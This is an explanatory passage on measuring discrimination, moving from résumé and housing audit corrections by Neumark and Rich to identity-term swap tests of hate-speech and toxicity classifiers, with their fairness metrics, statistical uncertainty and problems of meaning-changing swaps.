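Neumark and Rich extended the correction to all ten studies they could find with suitable data on race, ethnicity, immigration or sexual orientation. Six concerned jobs, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's, and four concerned rented housing. All ten had originally found discrimination. After the correction, all the housing estimates still showed it, but only six of the thirteen labour-market estimates did. The other seven fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The table gives some of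 the results in percentage points. The corrected estimate shows the effect through level.

| Applicants | Ordinary estimate | Corrected estimate | Standard error of corrected estimate | Standard deviation of unobservables relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish men, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 | 6.8 | 0.49 |
| Malays compared with Chinese, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 | 10.8 | 0.11 |
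| Middle Eastern men, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 | 2.4 | 1.03 |
| Gay men, Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 | 2.9 | 1.59 |
| Chinese applicants, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 | 4.6 | 1.46 |
| Pakistani applicants, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 | 7.8 | 0.97 |
| British applicants, Canada | −3.1 | +3.1 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Black applicants for housing, United States | −9.0 | −9.2 | 1.9 | 1.08 |

Seven of the labour-market estimates no longer show discrimination, but the reasons differ. The Belgian result changed sign, and the data were clearly inconsistent with equal variation between Turkish and Belgian applicants, which seriously challenges the original finding. The estimate for Pakistani applicants in Canada barely changed, but its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points. The Canadian data gave no reason to prefer the more complicated model, so losing statistical significance is not evidence that employers treated Pakistani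 applicants equally.

The Malaysian result is hard to believe. It implies that unobserved characteristics vary only about a ninth as much among Malay graduates as among Chinese graduates, and that employers valued Malays more even though they called back fewer of them. Neumark and Rich note that other findings from that study do not fit a simple account of discrimination against Malays. Such an extreme ratio may mean that the method's assumptions failed, even though the overidentification test did not reject them.

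Neumark and Rich suggest that the housing results held up because a landlord mainly wants to know whether a tenant can pay, which an application can convey well. An employer will work with the person for years and cares about many things that a résumé leaves out, so unequal variation in those things can matter more. The applicants in one of the Swedish housing studies also varied widely, which reduces the problem because the results no longer depend on a single standardisation level.

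Researchers can also plan for the correction from the start, as Neumark and colleagues did. They sent about 7,000 applications from fictitious men aged 29 to 31 or 64 to 66, and gave some of them extra skills such as Spanish or a college degree. For retail sales jobs, the callback rate was 20.9 percent for younger men and 14.7 percent for older men. With controls, the ordinary estimate of the age effect was −4.4 percentage points, but the corrected estimate, the effect through level, was −0.5. For security jobs, the correction made the estimated gap larger, from −2.8 to −5.8 points.

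The retail result is too uncertain to establish that discrimination disappears after the correction. The correction estimates variation from the effect of skills on callbacks, and in retail the skills barely predicted callbacks. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.9 points, so the data are compatible both with no age discrimination and with as much as the ordinary estimate showed. A study designed for this correction needs qualifications that have been shown to matter to employers.

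Some studies have found little sign of the bias that Heckman and Siegelman feared. Baert (2015), in *Field Experimental Evidence on Gender Discrimination in Hiring*, found no significant evidence of it, but Neumark and Rich note that the study's estimate of discrimination shrank and lost statistical significance after the correction.

### Is unequal variation a form of discrimination?

The correction treats the effect through variance as an error and removes it. But an employer who rejects a Black applicant because he thinks exceptional candidates are rarer among Black people has still acted on a belief about race. Neumark accepts that one might call this "second-moment" statistical discrimination. In statistics, the average is the first moment of a distribution and the variance is a second moment. He gives two reasons for measuring γ separately anyway.

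One is that, as far as he knows, legal scholars have not treated assumptions about variance as discriminatory, so γ captures the conduct that is most clearly illegal. But conduct can be unlawful even if scholars have not discussed it. Neumark and Rich quote a federal regulation under which employers must judge each applicant by what that person can do, "not on the basis of any characteristics generally attributed to the group". This wording seems to cover assumptions about a group's variation as well as its average.

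His other reason, which he finds more compelling, is that the effect of variance is an artefact of the study. Researchers give all their applicants nearly the same qualifications, whereas real applicants range from weak to strong. Greater variation hurts a group at one end of this range and helps it at the other, so a study at only one level can find a large gap that would not appear in the whole pool. A penalty, by contrast, applies to every member of the group. Neumark and Rich say that unequal variances would not bias a study whose applicants matched the real pool.

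Under the model's formulas, this is true only if the average applicant is exactly at the threshold. Suppose instead that real applicants average one unit below it, with a standard deviation of one unit in résumé quality. With the same unequal variation as before and no penalty, employers would call back about 29 percent of white applicants and 24 percent of Black applicants. This gap is about half as large as when every applicant is one unit below the threshold. Employers who receive many applications for each job are likely to reject most of them, so unequal variation may well affect callbacks outside the study.

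Another argument for calling it discrimination is that a cautious employer might avoid a group he considers unpredictable, even if he thinks its members are just as productive on average. Neumark and Rich reply that the minority group had the higher estimated variance in only about half of their estimates. In the Belgian study, the Turkish applicants had the lower variance, which cautious employers would prefer, yet the difference in variance hurt their chances. Neumark and Rich concede that this reply may be too strong, because a model of cautious employers might produce different estimates. Even without caution, under the threshold model, an employer who wants only the candidate most likely to be good enough will treat two identical résumés differently if he thinks one group varies more.

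As with differences in averages, the case for discrimination is strongest in correspondence studies, where the applicants are fictitious and any difference in variation exists only in employers' beliefs. If the names signal only race, a callback gap between otherwise identical applicants is therefore good evidence of unequal treatment at the quality level the researcher chose. It is much weaker evidence about how employers treat better or worse applicants from the same groups. Studies can address this by sending applications across a wide range of quality and reporting the gap at each level.

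## How is an identity-term swap test run and scored?

To run a swap test, an auditor chooses a set of identity terms, collects or writes sentences that contain them, swaps the terms, runs every version through the classifier and compares the outputs. The result depends on which terms and sentences the auditor picks and how they score the comparison.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw compiled a list of 51 terms, from "gay" and "Muslim" to "Canadian" and "middle aged", to test a toxicity classifier. The classifier had been trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments, and the researchers blamed this imbalance for the classifier's false positives.

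A list of identity terms made for one country may not suit another. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) needed more than a translated English list for *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*. Their 85 Dutch terms cover Moroccans, a prominent minority in the Netherlands, but not Sikhs, whom they considered irrelevant to Dutch hate speech. They also listed nouns and adjectives separately because the two can differ in Dutch, as with "Nederlander" (a Dutch person) and "Nederlands" (the adjective).

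Dixon and colleagues turned scores into flags by choosing, for each model, the threshold at which its false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. Wang and Song used four models that returned labels directly. They gave all four the same instructions and set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero.

### Templates

Dixon and colleagues put each term into templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. In real comments, a classifier might make more mistakes about one group because people write about that group in ways that are harder to classify. Templates rule this out by using the same sentences for every group.

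The labels in a test set can be wrong, and Dixon and colleagues did not have anyone check theirs. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built their set, *HateCheck*, more carefully. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. From this they developed 29 tests, each covering one kind of expression. Eighteen cover hateful content, such as threats and dehumanising descriptions, and 11 cover harmless content that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants", which contrasts with "I hate immigrants".

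Five trained annotators judged each of the 3,901 sentences. For 22 sentences, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues removed these and every other sentence from the same templates, because removing only the disputed sentences would have left some groups with fewer tests than others. Of the 3,728 sentences that remained, 2,947 come from the 421 templates that Wang and Song later used (325 hateful and 96 non-hateful), each filled in for the seven groups.

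The sentences in HateCheck average fewer than nine words and make sense without context, unlike many real posts. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness. A shared template also has to work for every group, so it cannot contain abuse specific to one group, such as misogynistic tropes. A classifier could therefore treat all seven groups equally on the templates and still miss much of the abuse that women receive.

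### Swapping words in real comments

An auditor can instead take real comments and replace the identity terms using a word list. Garg and colleagues did this with comments from an internet forum, scoring only those of up to ten tokens (the words or other units that a classifier reads) because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense.

Longer comments often refer to a group more than once, and not always by name. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where changing only the first word would sound odd. Swaps can also produce ungrammatical text. Bauer and colleagues replaced each Dutch term only with terms of the same type and part of speech, but still turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". They also tried keeping only the swaps that GPT-2, an early language model, rated at least as probable as the original, but this still allowed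 "coming out as young" as a replacement for "coming out as female".

If a classifier scores such a sentence differently, the cause may be the broken grammar or the strange meaning rather than the group.

### Rewriting comments with a language model

Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, used a language model to rewrite comments. They gave it a comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". In one case, it changed a comment about headscarves and Muslim women into one about yarmulkes and Jewish men, changing the garment to match the group. The model produced up to 16 rewrites per comment, and software selected the best one for human raters.

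Fryer and colleagues wanted the rewritten comments as a whole to be as complex as real ones, to cover a range of topics and to read naturally. Each rewrite also had to pass four checks:

- It is fluent and consistent.
- It no longer refers to the original group, even indirectly. "Bathroom bill", for example, counts as a reference to transgender people.
- It deserves the same label as the original.
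- It scores at least 2 out of 4 for similarity of meaning.

The table compares four methods by the percentage of results that passed on 200 non-toxic comments that mentioned Islam. The comments came from a collection of nearly 2 million released with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019).

| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 46.6 | 87.6 | 33.0 |
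| Replacing listed words with Christian equivalents | 96.5 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Polyjuice, an earlier text generator | 71.2 | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| Rewriting with a large language model | 95.7 | 71.1 | 62.3 |

The word list did best, but this method suits Islam because "mosque" and "Quran" have obvious Christian equivalents. In smaller samples about Jewish, transgender, and gay, lesbian or bisexual people, the word list and the language model performed about equally, and neither passed much more than half the time. Replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes", for instance, leaves a comment that is still about transgender issues. Three of the researchers rated the texts, but they did not know which method had produced each one.

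The language model's rewrites are more varied, but the resulting matched pairs are less tightly controlled. In one comment, the model replaced "Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia, Qatar" with "Democrats, Republicans, Supreme court". If the score changes, the auditor cannot tell which part of the edit caused it.

Among the rewrites that passed, Perspective API's toxicity score fell by an average of 0.15 with the language model and 0.08 with the word list. Fryer and colleagues suggest that more varied rewrites may expose problems that word lists miss. But the language model also often removes religion altogether, whereas the word list compares Muslims with Christians. Deletion, which also removes religion, lowered the score by 0.17. The classifier may therefore have been reacting to any mention of religion, which Fryer and colleagues also consider possible.

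### The counterfactual token fairness gap

The simplest way to score a swap test is to measure how far the output moves. Garg and colleagues write f(x) for the classifier's score on a text x, and Φ(x) for the set of texts that swapping produces from it. A classifier is counterfactually fair, within a tolerance ε, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

Counterfactual token fairness is the same condition when the swaps replace only identity terms. Few classifiers will meet a strict tolerance on every pair, so in practice auditors report the average change. The counterfactual token fairness gap of a text is

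Gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

The gap for a whole dataset is the average over its texts.

In Garg and colleagues' example, a classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" lowered the score to 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.04 with "Christian" and 0.02 with "straight". The gap for the sentence is the average of the four changes (0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96), which is 0.78. The same calculation for "Some people are straight" gives 0.42. This gap is also large, although the classifier scored the sentence correctly, because the formula uses only the size of each change and not its direction.

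Of 50 terms from Dixon and colleagues' list, Garg and colleagues used 35 in training and kept others back to see whether any improvement would carry over. They tried three ways of reducing the gap:

- **Blindness** replaces every identity term with the same placeholder before the classifier reads the text.
- **Augmentation** adds swapped copies of the training comments, with the same labels as the originals.
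- **Logit pairing** adds a penalty during training, λ|g(x) − g(x′)|, where g is the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability. A larger λ pushes the two scores closer together.

| Training method | Gap on non-toxic comments | Gap on toxic comments | Gap on non-toxic comments, terms not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
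| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

Blindness and logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the terms used in training, but no method reduced it much for new terms. An audit that uses the same word list as the developer could therefore make a classifier look much fairer than it is.

A classifier can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. The blind classifier gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag both. The classifier trained with logit pairing gave both 0.14, but it missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught and caught only 20 that the original had missed. Some of the 83 were asymmetric counterfactuals, in which the two versions deserve different labels.

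### Net and gross measures

Housing researchers have long debated how to count paired tests with opposite results. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) describes two measures. Gross adverse treatment is the share of tests in which the white tester fared better. Net adverse treatment is that share minus the share in which the minority tester fared better. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study, the gross measure was 8.4 percent and the net measure was 4.9 percentage points.

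The gross measure overstates discrimination because it includes chance events, such as a landlord letting the flat between the two visits. Chance should favour each tester equally often, so the net measure removes its effect by subtracting the share of pairs in which the minority tester was favoured from the share in which the white tester was. But the net measure understates discrimination if some agents really treat white testers worse, for instance by steering them away from certain homes. Those cases cancel out real discrimination against minority testers elsewhere.

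Pitingolo and Ross (2015), in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, report that in tests of homes for sale, the gross measure was often 30 to 40 percentage points higher than the net measure. They favour the net measure, partly because a small study found no sign that it was too low. That study sent three testers, two of them of the same race, to each agent, and used differences between the two same-race testers to measure how much variation came from chance.

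The same measures apply to a swap test. Suppose an auditor runs each of 200 templates with term A and with term B. The classifier flags 12 templates only when they contain term A and 4 only when they contain term B, and it treats the other 184 the same with either term.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discordance (any difference) | (12 + 4) / 200 | 8% |
| Gross measure for term A | 12 / 200 | 6% |
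| Gross measure for term B | 4 / 200 | 2% |
| Net gap | (12 − 4) / 200 | 4 points |

If the classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the counterfactual token fairness gap equals the discordance, 0.08. It would still be 0.08 if the classifier flagged 4 templates only with A and 12 only with B, even though B, rather than A, would then have more flags. This absolute gap therefore cannot show which group is at a disadvantage, while the net gap can. But the net gap would be zero if the classifier flagged 8 templates only with A and 8 only with B, so auditors should report both gaps.

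There is less reason to rely on the net measure alone here than in housing. A trained classifier normally returns the same output for the same sentence, whereas a flat may be rented to someone else between two testers' visits. The change in wording therefore caused all 16 differences, although some might have occurred with any change of wording.

McNemar's test shows whether a 12–4 split could easily arise by chance. It ignores the 184 templates on which the outputs agreed and treats the other 16 as tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 12 or more heads is 2,517/65,536, or 3.8 percent. Doubling it to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives an exact p-value of about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

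With so few differences, a single template can change whether the result is statistically significant. A 13–3 split would give a p-value of 0.02. If the auditor ran 400 templates and found a 24–8 split, the net gap would still be 4 points, but the p-value would fall to 0.007.

### Excess error

The auditor cannot tell from the net gap which group is worse off without knowing which templates are hateful. If all 200 are hateful, the classifier misses more attacks on group B. If they are all harmless, it wrongly flags more sentences about group A. The auditor therefore has to calculate the rate of missed attacks and the rate of wrong flags separately.

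Röttger and colleagues reported one accuracy figure for each group. One of their classifiers was right on only 34.9 percent of the sentences about women, compared with 69 to 74 percent for the other six groups. Such a large difference is clearly a problem, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the difference came from missed abuse and how much from wrongly flagged harmless text. Two groups could also have the same accuracy even if the classifier missed abuse of one and wrongly flagged harmless sentences about the other.

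Dixon and colleagues did separate the two kinds of error. For false positives, they added up the absolute differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on all the sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate on sentences containing term t. They calculated the same sum for false negatives. Adding 4,620 Wikipedia passages to the training data, chosen to supply harmless uses of the affected terms, reduced the false positive sum by 29 percent, while adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it. Like Garg and colleagues' gap, these sums ignore the direction of the differences. They also combine all the terms into one number.

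The excess error that Wang and Song used in 2026 keeps the direction and gives each group its own figure. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the classifier gets template t wrong for group g, and 0 if it gets it right. For a set T of templates and a set G of groups, the excess error of group g is

Δ(g) = (1/|T|) Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/(|G| − 1)) Σₕ e(t, h) ]

The inner sum covers every group h other than g. For each template, the formula subtracts the other groups' average error from group g's error, then averages the differences over all templates. Wang and Song calculate this average once for the 325 hateful templates, where an error is missed abuse, and once for the 96 non-hateful ones, where an error is a wrongly flagged sentence.

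Suppose a classifier misses 26 of the 325 hateful templates (8 percent) when they mention women, and an average of 2 percent when they mention each of the other six groups. The excess error for women is then 6 percentage points. A positive excess error on hateful templates means that a group gets less protection from abuse than the others, while on non-hateful templates it means that the classifier suppresses more harmless speech about that group. With only two groups, the excess error is the net gap with a sign that shows which group has more errors.

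Excess error is a relative measure, so the figures for all the groups add up to zero. If the classifier missed 8 percent of the templates for women and none for anyone else, each of the other six groups would have an excess error of −1.3 points, even though the classifier made no errors on them. A classifier that missed half the abuse against each group would have an excess error of zero for all of them. Auditors therefore need to report the ordinary error rates too. The measure also assumes that each template deserves the same label for every group.

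### Measuring uncertainty

The 325 hateful templates produce 2,275 sentences across seven groups. Sentences from the same template are not independent evidence, because a classifier that handles an unusual phrase poorly may get it wrong for several groups at once. Adding groups to the same templates produces more sentences but doesn't show whether the result would hold for other wording.

Wang and Song therefore resample whole templates, keeping all seven versions of each together, a method called bootstrapping. They draw templates at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with, and then recalculate the excess error. They do this 2,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results forms the confidence interval. The interval is wider when a few templates account for most of the difference. It is also wider when there are fewer templates, because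 each error then changes a group's error rate more. One error changes the rate by about 1 percentage point among the 96 non-hateful templates, compared with 0.3 points among the 325 hateful ones.

Even whole templates may not be fully independent, because HateCheck includes misspelled versions of some of its sentences. One of Wang and Song's models tended to get a sentence and its misspelled version wrong together, with a correlation of 0.55. Resampling each sentence along with its misspelled versions would be more cautious and would probably give wider intervals.

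Testing many groups also increases the chance of a false alarm. Four models, seven groups and two kinds of error produce 56 intervals. If there were no real differences, about three of them would exclude zero by chance, so an interval that only just excludes zero is weak evidence of a difference.

These intervals show how much the result for one fixed classifier might change with other templates of the same kind. They do not cover real posts, which may differ from any template, or a retrained version of the classifier. Dixon et al. and Garg et al. trained each of their models ten times because two training runs on the same data can produce different classifiers. An auditor of a commercial system usually sees only one version and may have to repeat the test whenever the operator updates it.

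## Does swapping the identity term change what the sentence means?

The net gap and excess error both assume that a sentence's correct label stays the same whichever group it mentions. If the correct label changes with the identity term, a good classifier will change its output too, and a swap test will count that as bias. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that benchmarks built on pairs of swapped sentences implicitly attribute any difference in output to the group.

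### The warranted difference

Let d(x) be the score that a sentence x deserves under the operator's policy, and let x′ be the same sentence with another identity term. The gap between the classifier's scores then has two parts:

f(x) − f(x′) = b + [d(x) − d(x′)]

Here b is the bias, the part of the gap that the two sentences don't justify. The term in brackets is the warranted difference. A swap test measures b alone only if both sentences deserve the same score.

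Neumark's equation for hiring tests has the same form, but it replaces the warranted difference with the difference between the two groups' average unobservables. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 comments attacking Muslims and changes "Muslims" to "Christians". If the correct scores for the new versions are 0.2 lower on average, a perfectly accurate classifier will show a gap of 0.2. Collecting 10,000 comments of the same kind would not remove this gap. Warranted differences in opposite directions can cancel out in a net gap, but they all add to the counterfactual token fairness gap, which ignores direction.

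Identity-term swaps differ from hiring audits in two ways. In a correspondence study, a difference between applicants that exists only in the employer's mind is part of the discrimination. A classifier, however, has to label a sentence by its meaning, and common beliefs about a group are part of that meaning. A classifier that has not learned a stereotype about Muslims cannot recognise an attack that relies on it. Swapped sentences are also easier to check, because anyone can read both and judge whether they deserve the same label, whereas a hiring researcher cannot go back and observe a tester's handshake.

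### How a swap can change the meaning

The table gives an example of each of the main problems.

| Problem | Original | After the swap | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | "That's so gay" | "That's so straight" | People use "gay" as an insult, but not "straight" |
| Stereotype | A post calling Muslims terrorists | The same post about Jews | The stereotype is not one that people usually apply to Jews |
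| Several senses | "She drove straight home" | "She drove gay home" | The original mentions no group, and the new version is nonsense |
| Political phrase | "Black power" | "White power" | A slogan of Black political movements becomes a white supremacist one |
| Markedness | "Black president" | "White president" | The deserved label stays the same, but the phrase becomes unusual |

Whether a pair is an asymmetric counterfactual depends on the sentence as well as on the two terms. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. The post remains hateful if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but not if it is replaced with "women", because women as a group have no other country to go back to. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a fixed list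 of interchangeable terms.

Some changes in meaning are easy to miss. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, discuss the sentence "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women", which implies that women are less qualified. The same sentence about men does not carry quite the same harm. When they built a set of such sentence pairs, they had to remove slurs with no equivalent for another group. They also removed ironic posts, because swapping the group sometimes made them more harmful.

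Templates such as HateCheck's avoid most of these problems, but only by leaving out abuse specific to one group, which may be where a classifier treats the groups most differently.

### Toxic comments lost by equalising scores

Garg and colleagues found that asymmetric pairs matter in practice. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 toxic comments their classifier no longer caught after logit pairing had asymmetric counterfactuals. None of the 20 toxic comments it newly caught had them. If asymmetry were unrelated to the losses, a split this uneven would happen only about one time in a thousand.

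The count depends on one person's judgement. The other 56 lost comments need a different explanation. The new classifier gave an identity term on its own an average toxicity score of 0.12. Some of these comments may have dropped below the threshold because their identity terms now added little to the score.

Garg and colleagues' main remedy is to concentrate on harmless comments. A harmless comment about one group will usually stay harmless when another group is swapped in, whereas a comment that is toxic because it attacks a particular group will often stop being toxic. This is a sensible rule, although "black power" is an exception. Its main drawback is that an auditor who leaves out hateful comments can find only wrongly flagged speech, and cannot tell whether the classifier misses more abuse of one group than of another.

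The rule worked less well for training. When the researchers applied logit pairing only to harmless comments, the gap on toxic comments also fell, from 0.241 to 0.029. The network had learned to treat identity terms as near-synonyms everywhere. In a version with a stronger penalty, the average similarity between its internal representations of two terms was 0.81 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.25 in the original classifier. A developer who equalises scores only on comments where this is appropriate may therefore also equalise them on other comments.

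### Filtering swaps by likelihood

An alternative is to keep the hateful sentences and discard only the swaps that change their meaning. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, automated this with GPT-2. For each sentence x, they kept a swapped version x′ only if

P(x) ≤ P(x′)

P(x) is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the whole sentence, calculated by multiplying each word's probability given the words before it. Training on internet text gave GPT-2 many of that text's stereotypes. The researchers expected it to assign a lower probability to a sentence about terrorism if another group replaced Muslims, so the filter would discard that swap.

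Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues applied the method to about 2 million posts from Gab, a social media site, each mentioning one of 77 group terms. In 2.9 percent of the posts, the original term made the sentence more probable than any alternative did. For their 2021 paper, they took 500 of these posts, removed the term and asked three annotators to choose it from four options. The annotators were right 74.88 percent of the time, while guessing would have given 25 percent, so the wording of these posts points to a particular group.

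A second check was closer to what a swap test needs. Annotators saw a sentence with two possible swaps and chose the one that better preserved its hatefulness and likelihood. They agreed with the language model 63.07 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The researchers did the annotation in both checks themselves, preferring experts because stereotypes might affect other people's judgements.

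The researchers then used the filtered pairs for logit pairing. The table shows results for classifiers trained on about 27,000 labelled Gab posts. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The gaps are in raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, so they can exceed 1.

| Training method | F1 for hate speech | Gap on neutral templates | Gap on stereotyped sentences |
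|---|---|---|---|
| No logit pairing | 73.3 | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| Logit pairing on harmless posts only | 70.0 | 1.98 | 0.76 |
| Logit pairing on swaps that pass the likelihood filter | 73.3 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The filter reduced the gap on neutral templates without making the classifier less accurate. The last column is harder to interpret because the filter was supposed to let a classifier keep treating stereotyped sentences differently, yet the gap on them fell by about two-thirds. In 2020, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues expected a fair classifier to show a larger gap on such sentences, but their classifier's gap fell from 0.50 to 0.04. They suggested that this was partly because stereotypes are not always hateful. In 2021, they used the same kind of sentences but counted a smaller gap as fairer. The results therefore do not show that the filter preserves warranted differences.

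The filter relies on how likely a sentence is, which does not measure what it means. "I hate Jains" is probably less likely than "I hate Muslims" because people write about Jains less often, but both should get the same label. The filter would discard this useful comparison. It can also accept bad ones: in the Dutch audit, the same rule allowed "coming out as young".

The rule's result also depends on which sentence the auditor starts with. If GPT-2 rates "That's so gay" as more probable than "That's so straight", the filter rejects the change from "gay" to "straight" but accepts the reverse. In a template test, neither version is the original, so the rule doesn't determine whether to keep the pair. A classifier built on a language model may also share the filter's stereotypes, in which case the filter could remove the sentences on which the classifier is most biased.

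### Training on edited text

Developers who add edited sentences to their training data must also decide how to label them. The augmentation method that Garg and colleagues tested copies the original label, which will be wrong for an asymmetric pair. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) studied a different kind of edit, in which people change a text as little as possible to flip its label, for example from sexist to not sexist.

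They trained some classifiers only on original texts and others on a mix of original and edited texts. They tested both groups on HateCheck and on posts from other datasets that contained identity or gender terms. The table shows the results for classifiers based on BERT, a widely used language model.

| Test | Harmless texts flagged: original data | Harmless texts flagged: with edited data | Harmful texts missed: original data | Harmful texts missed: with edited data |
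|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, other datasets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, other datasets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

Edited data helped the classifiers catch more abuse, but in three of the four tests the classifiers also flagged more harmless texts. Edits to identity or gender terms tended to cause the most false positives. Sen and colleagues suggest that such edits teach a classifier to rely on these terms even when the context is harmless. Mixing different kinds of edits reduced the problem.

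This shows that training on closely matched sentences can strengthen the association between group terms and abuse, which developers want to weaken. Adding ordinary swaps may not have the same effect, because Sen and colleagues edited sentences to change their labels, while a swap is meant to preserve the label.

### Markedness

A swap can also distort a test when both versions deserve the same label. English-language writers often mention a person's race or sex only if it differs from what they regard as the default. They write "female CEO" for a woman but usually just "CEO" for a man. Linguists call this markedness and describe "female CEO" as marked and "CEO" as unmarked. Templates don't reflect this convention, so they produce "White president" as often as "Black president".

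Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found evidence that this affects bias tests. They studied sentiment rather than hate speech, training language models of various sizes on 11,855 labelled sentences to classify text as negative, neutral or positive. They then tested the models on three sets of templates covering six racial groups. One set contained neutral job descriptions, such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics."

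For each group, the researchers calculated how often a model wrongly labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative, then subtracted the average rate for all six groups. On one set of templates, most models made this error significantly more often for sentences about White people. On the job descriptions, only some models did so, but all of them wrongly labelled sentences about White people as positive less often than average. The results were similar when the researchers prompted models to classify the sentences without training them further.

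Averaged over the three sets, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of wrong negative labels ranged from 2.0 percentage points for Llama-3-8B to 20.7 points for Llama-2-13B. White sentences had either the highest or the lowest rate of wrong negative labels 58 percent of the time, and either the highest or the lowest rate of wrong positive labels every time. With six groups, chance alone would put any one group at an extreme a third of the time.

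Kohankhaki and colleagues believe that the models only appear to be biased against White people. They suggest that the models handle phrases such as "White cartoonist" poorly because such phrases are rare in the training text. Sentences about men and heterosexual people, two other unmarked groups, showed similar patterns, which supports this explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), cites related findings for older models. GPT-3 produced more negative text when a prompt specified White people, and Gopher tended to classify text about Black, White and Muslim people as toxic more often than text about other groups.

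The explanation is still unproven. Kohankhaki and colleagues say that confirming it would probably require training a language model from scratch on text that states everyone's race consistently. There are other possibilities:

- Writers may specify that someone is White mainly when they discuss racism or racial conflict. The models could then have learned a negative association with the word, however rare or common it is.
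- The result could depend on a few words. Every template set contains three times as many sentences about American Indians as about White people, which suggests that the researchers used fewer terms for White people. A peculiarity of the word "White" could affect the whole group, just as one unusual name can distort a correspondence study.
- The wording of the templates could matter. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* investigates whether bias scores change when researchers reword templates without changing their meaning. But Kohankhaki and colleagues found similar patterns in three different sets, so a quirk of one set cannot be the whole explanation.
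- The models could really be biased against text about White people. An auditor who accepts the gaps they expected and dismisses the others as artefacts will never learn anything surprising from a test.

An unusual phrase for one group can hide bias against another. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags an extra 5 percent of sentences because they mention Black people, and an extra 4 percent because they specify "White," which is unusual. A test that compares the two groups will show a gap of only 1 percentage point. The models in the study often showed similar gaps for African American and White sentences, so comparing only those two groups could have made the models look fair.

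Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version that does not mention race, so the auditor can compare "a cartoonist" with both "a White cartoonist" and "a Black cartoonist". This shows how much each description changes the model's output. However, a model may associate "cartoonist" with a mixture of groups, so the unmarked version is not simply a sentence about a White person. The study's newest models date from 2024, and some of the newer ones had smaller gaps, so the effect may be weaker in today's moderation systems.

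### Subtracting a human benchmark

A more direct repair is to ask people to rate both sentences, and to subtract the difference in their ratings from the difference in the classifier's scores:

Excess gap = [f(x) − f(x′)] − [h(x) − h(x′)]

Here h(x) is the human rating, such as the share of raters who consider the sentence hateful. Suppose a classifier scores two versions of a sentence 0.80 and 0.50, while 70 percent of raters call the first hateful and 50 percent the second. The classifier's gap is 0.30 and the human gap is 0.20, so the excess gap is 0.10. With this method, the auditor can keep asymmetric pairs and hateful sentences that a filter would remove from the test.

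The classifier's scores and the human ratings have to be on the same scale. In this example, the classifier might give 0.80 to any sentence that 70 percent of raters call hateful, and 0.50 to any that half of them do, regardless of the group. The excess of 0.10 would then come from the mismatch between the scales, not from bias. The auditor should first check how the classifier's scores correspond to human ratings across a broad range of texts.

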